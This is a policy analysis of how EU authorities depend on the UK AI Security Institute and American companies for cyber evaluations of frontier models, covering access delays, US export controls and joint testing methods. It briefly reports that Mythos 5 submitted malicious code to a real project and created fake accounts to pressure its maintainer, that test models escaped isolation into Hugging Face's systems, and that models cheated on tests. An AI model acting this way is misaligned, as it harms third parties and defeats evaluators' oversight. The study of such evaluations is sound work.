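More documents rely on The Last Ones, directly or indirectly, than the table lists. The European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, publicly supported the ESRB's warning, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). A German lobbying letter, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), uses Mythos Preview's success on the 32-step attack to argue that Europe must act. The think tank cep cites AISI to support its claim that models went from completing fewer than 2 attack steps to more than 20 in under two years.

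With the ESRB's note and warning and the ECB's letter, that makes six documents. The finding in all six comes from one set of tests run by one institute, though someone who read them all might think that six institutions had confirmed it.

If six teams had each run the first version of Mythos Preview ten times on the same range and each had seen three successes, the combined 18 successes in 60 attempts would give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 43% for the success rate. If six documents instead cite the same ten attempts, the interval remains 7% to 65%.

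A figure's meaning can also change when one document takes it from another. cep states that an attack now costs about €75, converting a £65 estimate from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Both amounts are close to the $85 that AISI reported for one full-budget attempt by Opus 4.6 at The Last Ones, so all three probably describe the same thing. If so, €75 is the cost of one attempt by a model that never completed the attack.

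The Commission's Action Plan cites the same AISI post as the ESRB, but for a different experiment, on the narrower tasks that AISI uses to estimate time horizons. This second set of tasks adds some independent support. However, AISI selected both sets and ran the models on them, so a weakness in its general approach could affect both results.

### Tests that Europeans did run

Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CERT-EU had built its own system for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. It used publicly available models. Several AI agents, each specialised in one type of vulnerability, examine an application's source code, try to exploit what they find and share their discoveries. The system then writes a patch for each confirmed flaw. CERT-EU says the system consistently found real, exploitable vulnerabilities in production-grade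 applications, and that the team reported all of them to the software's maintainers.

This first-hand European evidence bears directly on the Commission's claim that existing AI can already help defenders. But CERT-EU did not publish which models it used, how many applications it tested or how often the agents failed, so nobody can compare its results with AISI's or use them to track progress. The Commission's claim also covers open-source models, and CERT-EU does not say whether its system used any.

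Germany's Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy helped create ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities. *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity* (Max Planck Society, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them (17%), GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%) and Opus 4.6 only 15 (2%). These results, from different tasks than AISI's, support AISI's finding that the two newer models were far ahead of earlier ones.

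The test was only partly European and only partly independent. Thorsten Holz, the institute's scientific director, said in Science Media Center's *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit?* (2026) that his team had developed the benchmark with two American universities and with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers needed Anthropic's help because Mythos Preview was not publicly available. The figures were public in May, but neither the Commission nor the ESRB cited them in July, although the Commission does cite an open letter on AI and security that Holz signed.

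These documents are prominent, public ones rather than a random sample of European assessments. Most come from EU bodies, Germany or France, and financial supervisors account for a large share. Agencies elsewhere also wrote about the subject. For example, Hungary's cybersecurity agency, NKI, discussed Mythos Preview in *Új korszak vagy tempóváltás?* ("New era or change of pace?"). National agencies may also hold classified results that they would never cite. All of these documents predate the September reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The documents are good evidence that leading EU authorities relied on foreign measurements in the spring and summer of 2026, but they cannot show what share of all European assessments did so.

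### Findings, methods and permission

Dependence can mean using other people's findings, using their methods and software, or needing their permission to test. An authority can depend on others in one way but not another. A European laboratory that tests an open-weight model with British software needs nobody's permission and produces its own findings. The Max Planck researchers helped design their benchmark but could not run it on Mythos Preview without Anthropic.

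Reliance on others' findings is the clearest of the three in the documents. The ESRB, the ECB and the Commission all built on results they had no part in producing.

The documents contain less about methods and software. The obvious candidate for shared software is Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for evaluations. A tester supplies the tasks, a procedure for how the model works on them and a rule for scoring the answers, and Inspect runs the model and records each step. None of the documents from the Commission, CERT-EU, the ESRB or the ECB mentions Inspect, so they don't show whether European authorities use it. The AI Office does take part in an international network that AISI coordinates, which the Commission describes as "an important platform" for developing common evaluation methods. The AI Office's future tests may therefore resemble British ones.

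Relying on Inspect would create only mild dependence. Anyone can read the code, change it and keep a working copy, even if AISI stops maintaining it. The main risk is a hidden error that affects British and European results alike. The choice of tasks matters more than the software, so a European team that used Inspect with its own tasks would still produce a largely separate measurement.

The need for permission is well documented. The BSI could not test Mythos Preview in April, and eurozone banks still had no access to such models in early July, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). The ESRB warned that EU institutions cannot count on early access to future models, because foreign jurisdictions govern most providers and any export controls on their models. The European Commission objects to "non-transparent, foreign-led processes"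 that often determine who can use the most advanced systems.

Institutions also rely on others' findings when they lack permission to test a model themselves. According to CryptoNewz's *‘Clock Is Ticking,’ ECB Warns Banks Over Mythos and AI Cyber Risks*, most eurozone banks had no access of their own, and Frank Elderson of the ECB wanted American banks to share their test findings with them.

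## Who decided when European bodies could test the models?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided who could test Mythos Preview. From June the US government also influenced access, first through export controls and later by asking companies to keep new models from British testers. EU bodies gained access only after months of negotiation. AISI usually received models before release, but it also depended on American consent, which it lacked for part of the autumn.

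### Anthropic chooses the first testers

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave the model to its Project Glasswing partners but withheld it from general release because of its cyber capabilities. It also gave the model to AISI, probably before the announcement. When Anthropic withheld a later model from AISI in September, the Financial Times called it the first time AISI had not received a major model before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

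No law required Anthropic to include AISI. The EU could not yet legally insist on equal treatment, because the Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act began only on 2 August, so until then EU bodies could only make requests. The European Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice.

At that hearing Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, confirmed that her office had talked with Anthropic but had not obtained the model. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, quotes her as saying that "in our analysis of the model" it had significant capabilities. Without access, her office must have based that analysis on published results or on what Anthropic told it. Sioli pointed out that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in August and had already signed the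 Code of Practice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said more bluntly that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed".

At the hearing, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, disagreed that the delay was dangerous, saying that companies were already using weaker models on the market to find and patch their own flaws. That is a reasonable argument about defence, but it doesn't help an authority that needs to know what the strongest model can do.

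Also in May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission. They warned that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new AI hacking tools and called for ENISA to receive access, The Next Web reported.

George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model and said the company had begun contacting member states. He said the aim was to ensure that Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure were "properly defended". LaCasse describes competitors as positioning themselves as alternatives to Anthropic. That is a plausible commercial motive, but OpenAI has not stated it.

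Anthropic made its own offer about three weeks later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (1 June 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the company would let ENISA join Project Glasswing and had told the Commission over the weekend. The Commission publicly welcomed only "potential future access", and an ENISA source said nothing was confirmed.

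By then the parties were discussing how ENISA would keep the model secure. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández quotes a source close to the talks who said the two sides still had to agree on terms and a framework for "secure access". The European side may therefore have caused part of the delay.

Events at AISI soon showed that such a model is hard to contain, even for an experienced laboratory. During AISI's cyber evaluations in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm but called it a serious incident.

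### The export controls of June

On 9 June Anthropic launched its next model in two versions. It made Fable 5 generally available with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the Mythos 5 launch took place through Project Glasswing "in collaboration with the US government".

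Despite that collaboration, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw both versions, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), published by the legal affairs site Lawfare. The restrictions applied to foreign users, but Anthropic suspended both versions for everyone.

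The US government's stated reason was the risk of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic complied but disputed how serious the problem was, calling it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Earlier IT Pro coverage, linked from *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access to end the controls. Both models returned on 1 July. The agreement therefore also gave Washington earlier access to future models.

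The controls lasted 19 days, so they can explain only part of ENISA's wait. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, 101 days after Bloomberg reported Anthropic's offer. Neither side has publicly explained the rest of the delay.

### Early access for the US government

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the US government examine top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not require a license, so on paper a company may refuse the examination and still release its model.

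Lawfare argues that the arrangement amounts to a licensing system in practice. In June the government had shown that it could force a company to withdraw a model, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both episodes give companies a strong reason to agree to a "voluntary" review.

The Trump administration soon also began deciding which companies and other bodies could use the latest models, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a July CNBC report, which ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Previously, Anthropic had chosen users through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar group called Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, describes this as a transfer of power from the companies to the government.

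A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases. But a government can influence who receives a restricted model without formally approving its release. CNBC's sources were anonymous, but the events of September support their account.

In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). European authorities therefore can't tell from public documents how long a US review takes or what must happen before an ally may begin its own.

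### ENISA gains access while AISI loses it

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. AISI had tested it before release, and ENISA had access within about a week. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA was also testing Mythos 5 (AFP, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

Regnier attributed the access to Mythos 5 to "constructive engagement with Anthropic". The Commission has not said whether pressure from Parliament made a difference. Its new legal powers may have helped conclude the talks, but Anthropic had agreed in principle two months before those powers took effect.

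Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, but Bloomberg reported that ENISA still lacked it when the agency began testing Mythos 5. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5's cyber performance across its internal tests. ENISA's results could therefore understate what the newest Anthropic model could do.

The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before release either, although comparable US organisations had. Anthropic names METR, an American non-profit, as one outside tester of the model. The Cabinet Office, responding for the British government, did not dispute the report. It said that AISI continued to work with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

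Anthropic had given no public reason for leaving AISI out, and the explanations others offered were uncertain. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, and saw Anthropic's decision as falling into line with the Trump administration. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain's regulation of online speech was to blame.

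On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. According to The Next Web's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the stated purpose was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

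That purpose could justify a short head start. If a new model can find flaws in government networks, the government has good reason to look for them before more people can use the model. But *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Keeping a model from AISI after its launch does little to limit who can use it.

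The request probably also explains why AISI was excluded from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and international partners. A senior US official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". But neither Anthropic nor the White House has confirmed that Washington asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same period, so either the US government had already finished reviewing that model or the policy had exceptions.

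On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the US administration had withdrawn its request, so developers could again give AISI models before release (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, Reuters in The Straits Times, 2026). The Reuters report gives no reason for the reversal, and neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented.

AISI's work in November supports the Telegraph's report. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and also examined Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later, Mowshowitz reviewed the system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests, and listed a section on AISI's testing (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

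The listing is good evidence that AISI had access to Mythos 5.2, probably before release. But it appears in the chapter on alignment, which concerns whether a model acts as its developers intend. Cybersecurity has its own chapter, so the listing does not show that AISI measured the model's ability to attack computer systems.

### How long Britain and the EU waited

The table counts days from a model's first release, even if only to a restricted group. The figures for ENISA are upper limits, because the Commission confirmed on 10 September that the agency had the models but did not say when access began.

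| Model | First release | AISI's access | ENISA's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April, restricted | Probably before release; results published after 6 days | None reported |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June, restricted | Probably before release; in use by July | Up to 93 days after release |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, restricted | Not before release | Still none around 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, public | Before release | Up to 7 days after release |
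| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November, restricted | Probably before release | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Before release | Unclear |

ENISA waited 156 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview to get any Mythos model. According to public evidence, AISI was using Mythos 5 by the end of July, at least 41 days before the Commission's confirmation. If AISI received it before launch, as the Financial Times' account implies, the gap could exceed 93 days.

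These delays are long compared with the pace of improvement. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow by about 57% in 93 days and slightly more than double in 156 days. This assumes that progress followed the trend at AISI's token limit, so it is only a rough guide to how far an assessment can fall behind.

The figures of 7 days for OpenAI's model and 93 for Anthropic's are hard to compare because the companies released the models differently. GPT-6 Astra was public, so outsiders could begin testing it with its safeguards on without a special agreement. Mythos 5 was never generally available, so ENISA needed Anthropic's permission to start. OpenAI's speed would mean more if ENISA were known to have a less restricted version of Astra.

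European testers could use Fable 5 while they waited, except during the June suspension, but it was a poor substitute for Mythos 5. When a request triggered Fable 5's safeguards, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, so a team that gave Fable 5 attack tasks could have measured Opus 4.8 by mistake. Fable 5.1 was more useful because Anthropic allowed all its users to search source code for vulnerabilities. From 1 September, a European laboratory could study that ability in the newest model without special permission, although the safeguards still blocked other risky cyber work.

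### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December

By December, AI companies had their own findings from models that no European authority was known to have tested. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. It urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

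On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards.

They had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They mention no other government. They date the discoveries only to "recent months" and are withholding the exact timelines, so outsiders cannot calculate how long Washington knew before its allies did.

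Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, told journalists on 3 December that the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. He did not name the affected algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he referred questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery and why the details remained secret. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) also identifies the NSA as the agency that briefed the NCSC.

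Whitehouse gave no date for the briefing, so it is impossible to say how much earlier Britain knew than the public did. His account indicates that the news came through the intelligence relationship, not through AISI's access to models. An outside evaluator that tests one model before release does not learn what the company has found with another model it has not shared.

Neither the companies' statement nor the Commission's response shows whether anyone had briefed the Commission, ENISA or a national agency in the EU before the NSA's public notice. Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν* ("Commission"), reports that on 3 December the Commission said it shared the NSA's concerns and called for rapid adoption of the Quantum Act, a proposed EU law. It kept 2030 as its target for protecting Europe's critical infrastructure. A classified briefing might have left no public trace, so the lack of an announcement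 does not prove that EU governments knew nothing.

The British briefing made a practical difference, although it did not change Britain's timetable, which also sets an end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research describing a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of cryptography intended to replace today's encryption. When the NSA issued its warning two days later, readers could not tell whether it concerned the same research. This mattered because a flaw in the replacement systems could be a reason to reconsider switching to them, while a flaw in current systems is a reason to switch sooner. Whitehouse could say that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms already in use.

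An authority with only the public notice could not have verified any of this. On 7 December, Clark and Roussi (2026) reported in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* that European cybersecurity officials and researchers feared having to rely on US intelligence agencies as the final judges of whether their digital infrastructure is secure.

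## Does it matter that the evaluators are outside the EU?

An evaluator's location affects who chooses the tests, who sees unpublished results and which government can interrupt the work, but not whether a model can take over a simulated network. Some objections to Europe's reliance on AISI are about having a single evaluator, and a second one in Canada or Japan would address them as well as one in France. Only an evaluator that answers to European authorities could address the other objections.

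### Copied errors and company influence

When many authorities cite one laboratory, they repeat its mistakes and sometimes add their own. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, argue that the EU should depend less on American frontier models because a foreign government can abruptly cut off access. They rely on AISI for evidence of what the models can do. They report its scores for Mythos Preview correctly, but add that the model struggled in a "hardened, actively defended environment". Neither of the ranges AISI described in April had active defenders, so its tests could not have shown this.

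Anyone can correct a mistake like that by reading AISI's original account. But errors in the measurement itself, such as the misconfiguration of Zero Energy, require a second laboratory, which could be in any country.

Company influence is a separate worry. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey point out that AI developers need enormous amounts of capital. They suggest that some announcements about dangerous cyber abilities are "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", a familiar sales tactic. Governments have interests too. In June the US government justified its export controls by citing the risk of a jailbreak in Fable 5. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic replied that every model it had tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. A European authority could not judge between these claims without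 an independent test.

Outside tests exist, and AISI sells no models. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google Public Policy Fellow writing for CEPA, says that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which suggests that it does not protect the companies that supply the models. However, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe AISI as relying on the companies' goodwill, which gives it a reason not to offend them. This reliance does not seem to have silenced AISI, which has bluntly reported cheating by OpenAI and Anthropic models. The remedy would be a legal right of access, and a European laboratory would have the same weakness without one.

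### How far evaluators agree

If different laboratories reached the same result for the same model, Europe would lose little by citing whichever published first. The evidence so far that they do is encouraging but limited. AISI and CAISI gave GLM-5.2 different tasks and reached roughly the same conclusion about its cyber ability. They assessed Kimi K3 together, so that result is not independent confirmation.

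Cyber evaluators should agree more easily than testers in many other fields, because a model either produces the flag or doesn't. In tests of fraud and data leaks, a judge has to decide whether the model behaved safely. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two AI judges disagreed with human annotators on such tasks about 23% and 28% of the time.

Those judges took part in the third exercise run by an international network of government AI institutes, in July 2025. The exercise also had a cybersecurity strand, led by AISI. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), the AI Office, AISI and Australia ran the cyber tests, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis.

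*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests meant to show how test settings affect results, not to rank models. The three members tested two open models, identified only as E and F, on two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79, most of them much easier. In the baseline runs, each model had ten attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and tools for running commands and Python programs. The testers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.7. They then changed one setting at a time.

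| What the testers varied | Values | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Set of tasks | Cybench or Intercode | The largest effect: with the standard prompt, model E solved 10.5% on Cybench and 67.5% on Intercode |
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values, while model F hardly changed |
| Token limit | 2.5 million or 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Prompt | Standard or two alternatives | No significant effect |
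| Tools | Command-line or Python tool removed | No significant effect |

The choice of tasks mattered far more than any technical setting, so a European laboratory would learn more from writing new tasks than from rerunning AISI's with slightly different settings.

Success rates also don't measure how many tokens a model uses. When the testers removed the Python tool on Intercode, both models found workarounds, but model E used 13 times as many tokens and model F used 120 times as many.

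The analysts also found faults in the tests. The prompt for one Intercode task directed the model to "encrypt.txt" instead of the real file, "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of model E's failed attempts and 40% of model F's. A stronger model might have worked around these faults, but they probably made both models look weaker than they were. Three laboratories using the same faulty task would have got the same wrong score, but the analysts found the mistake by reading the records of individual attempts.

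The exercise also produced its own copied error. In their detailed results, Seah and colleagues show that higher temperatures hurt model E, whose average Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings. Their list of key findings names model F instead, and UK AISI repeats the error in its summary. Contributors from nine institutions missed the mistake, so adding institutions does not by itself guarantee a careful check.

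Two of Seah and colleagues' findings have limited use for today's tests. Newer models gain a great deal from a larger token budget, as they had warned might happen. Seah and colleagues also found that uncertainty stopped falling much after five attempts per task. But on Intercode, five attempts at each of 79 tasks make 395 runs. Five attempts at a single cyber range make only five, so evaluators of ranges still need many more.

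The exercise is weak evidence of agreement between laboratories, because the results section pools the runs and gives no separate scores for AISI, Australia and the AI Office. It does show that the AI Office has worked with British and American tools. The testers standardised their setup around Inspect, ran CAISI's version of Cybench and analysed the results with AISI's statistical software.

### What the international network does now

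CAISI founded the network in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

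The members now work mainly on shared methods. In February 2026 they published a list of agreed practices and open questions. Later that year they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guidance advises independent evaluators on choosing tasks, drawing out a model's full ability, keeping logs and making results comparable. They next plan to agree on further practices, especially for testing AI agents.

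This work makes it safer to rely on foreign results, because an authority can compare two scores only if it knows how the testers obtained them. But shared methods do not give the EU a model to test or a right to see another member's unpublished findings.

### Political interruptions and Britain's own dependence

In June, Britain's close relations with Washington did not protect its access to Anthropic's models. After the US export controls took effect, the British government spent a weekend asking the White House to restore access. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of that.

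TNW reported that an official explained the White House's September request to keep new models from AISI by saying "Because they’re American companies". That reason would apply equally to an evaluator in Paris or Berlin. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before AISI regained access and conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. Their count begins with the first press report of the request, about three weeks after AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1.

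Woodward and Rogoyski count only two countries, the United States and China, as "producer states". They class all the others as "dependent states", though some depend more heavily than others. On this view, Britain is in the same position as the EU. AISI gives European authorities measurements separate from the American ones, but both AISI and any EU laboratory need permission from American companies, and sometimes the US government, to test.

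Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, is more confident. He told CEPA that the partnership with the US government was "very robust" and rested on Britain's membership of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of five English-speaking countries. The German Marshall Fund argues that trust between European and American cybersecurity specialists also survived the June controls. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied experts had signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the controls. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, took the October decision to let AISI resume as a sign of a softer US stance.

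Good relations among specialists did not prevent either interruption. Access returned both times, which supports the optimists, but an assessment delayed by weeks may arrive after the model is in use.

Adding a European evaluator would protect Europe when a political dispute affects one country, but not when a company withdraws a model worldwide. In June Anthropic switched off its two newest models for everyone, so a second laboratory would have lost them too. The September request, by contrast, concerned AISI, and ENISA was by then testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The risk of losing access is much smaller for open-weight models, since nobody can recall a copy that a laboratory has already downloaded.

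### Whose priorities, whose secrets

A government laboratory chooses its work to serve its own government. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network and that its participation should help "counter authoritarian influence". Most of CAISI's published cyber tests have been of Chinese open-weight models, which fits those aims.

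AISI's priorities could also change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build a British industry for testing and certifying AI, and they argue that wider use of Inspect would give British firms "a distinct advantage". They also note that moving away from pre-release testing would free up staff. Britain might reasonably do that, and the EU would then have fewer results to cite.

But CAISI also promises "gold-standard measurement science", and much of what it and AISI measure matters equally in Europe, where a flaw in the Chrome browser is as dangerous as it is in the United States. The argument about priorities is stronger for software that only Europeans use, such as a national identity system, because a foreign laboratory has little reason to design tests for it.

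Secrecy is harder to work around. In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) suggest that the AI Office and AISI recognise each other's evaluation results, and that each interpret the results separately where methods are uncertain. But they recommend separate work on evaluations that require highly sensitive information or privileged access to a model. Cyber tests before release usually require both, so the results that European authorities most need are among those that AISI is least free to share.

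Even advocates of openness accept some of this secrecy. Canada's AI safety institute has argued for maximum transparency in evaluation, but according to UK AISI it would still withhold cyber datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. A recent example of such secrecy is the classified briefing Britain received on the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December.

Ieva Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry and the Finnish security company WithSecure, writes in an article for CEPA that European institutions cannot help European operators repair vulnerabilities in time if they do not know which ones frontier models are finding. The institutions would need a list of those vulnerabilities, which an evaluation score does not provide.

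A European laboratory would own the findings from its own tests and could negotiate the right to warn European operators. That is an argument for a European evaluator over a second one elsewhere, but only if the European one gets access to the models. It would still not automatically receive other countries' secrets, and companies would ask it to keep theirs confidential.

### A regulator's need for its own evidence

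The AI Office needs more than other users of AISI's results do, because it must decide whether companies comply with the law. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that providers still partly define the standards the Office judges them by. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions.

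Suppose a provider stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and reports a low cyber score. A regulator that can repeat the test with 50 million tokens will find out whether the model was weak or the budget was too small. Without that ability, it has to accept the provider's explanation or hope somebody else has run the same test.

Besides testing, a public taxonomy of such choices could close this gap. Martino Lena herself proposes one, which would make the choices visible without dictating them. The AI Office could also hire an outside firm. It needs a tester that it can instruct and whose records it can inspect. AISI can decline a request because it belongs to another country's government, but an American or British contractor could accept one. The argument therefore supports an evaluation under European control, wherever the evaluators come from.

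### The case for relying on AISI

The best reason to rely on AISI is its record. In CEPA, Granados Hernández writes that it has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and that the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, called its work "world-leading". Before OpenAI released GPT-5, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. Although this example concerns biology rather than cybersecurity, it shows that a company will act on AISI's findings. Granados Hernández also writes that the institute is respected in Washington and Brussels. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that it could serve as an "honest broker" because neither AI superpower created it.

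Granados Hernández also concedes that AISI cannot impose its decisions on anyone and does not cover every kind of threat. Bradley helped create AISI but doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. European authorities also cannot use AISI's good record to assess a model that AISI has not received, as happened with Mythos 5.1.

The shortage of skilled people is another reason to be cautious about setting up a new laboratory. AISI has attracted experts even though it pays less than the private sector. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff its most important asset and warn against overstretching them. A European competitor might hire some of the same people and leave both teams weaker.

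That concern is serious but not decisive, because institutions also build expertise by doing the work. The AI Office had carried out no technical evaluations when Thurnherr and colleagues compared the two bodies in March 2025, but four months later it was running cyber tests with AISI and Australia. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest staff exchanges and joint funding for training, which would increase the supply of expertise instead of dividing it. France's institute INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. By that rule, an EU laboratory should repeat an AISI test only when a different result would lead European authorities to act differently.

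Security is a better argument against adding laboratories. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how OpenAI ran several models with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was isolated, and the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment, whereas many press accounts described the models as having gone rogue. Every laboratory that tests a powerful model in this way has to avoid the same mistakes.

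The combined risk grows with the number of sites. If each of *n* laboratories has an independent probability *q* of a serious incident in a given year, the probability of at least one incident is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is 5%, the probability is 5% for one laboratory, about 10% for two and 23% for five. Nobody knows the true *q*, and it surely differs between laboratories, but the calculation shows why a company might prefer a few well-secured testers.

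One more public evaluator would still be a small addition to the number of organisations with access. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Anthropic extended access to Mythos Preview to about 150 further organisations in fifteen countries in June. The comparison isn't exact, because evaluators often want a version with fewer safeguards, but it suggests that a new evaluator's security standards matter more than the addition of one more organisation.

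Companies also complain about duplicated work. Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026) warns that if EU and partner-country efforts diverge, developers may face several inconsistent procedures, which would slow the release of tools that defenders need. Granados Hernández fears similar inconsistency among the separate efforts of the G7, the EU, the US and the United Nations.

Both writers object mainly to inconsistency, which common methods can reduce without leaving all the testing to one body. The delay need not be long, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days and a European team could work at the same time. Companies would still have to provide access and staff for each evaluator, but this burden would be modest if the evaluators agreed on what to ask for.

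### Did Europe exclude itself?

In her CEPA article, Ilves puts much of the blame for the EU's lack of access to Mythos Preview on Europe, citing a decade of misguided regulation and a shortage of expertise. She also cites Washington's declining trust in its allies. Anthropic may have avoided the AI Act's duties by keeping the model in a closed preview and off the European market. If so, the exclusion was a rational choice.

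The lack of a secure European laboratory is the more convincing part of this explanation, since Anthropic and ENISA later had to negotiate terms for secure access. The part about regulation fits later events less well, since Anthropic and OpenAI both gave ENISA access to models around the time the Commission's enforcement powers began. Britain, which has no equivalent law, lost access twice that same year.

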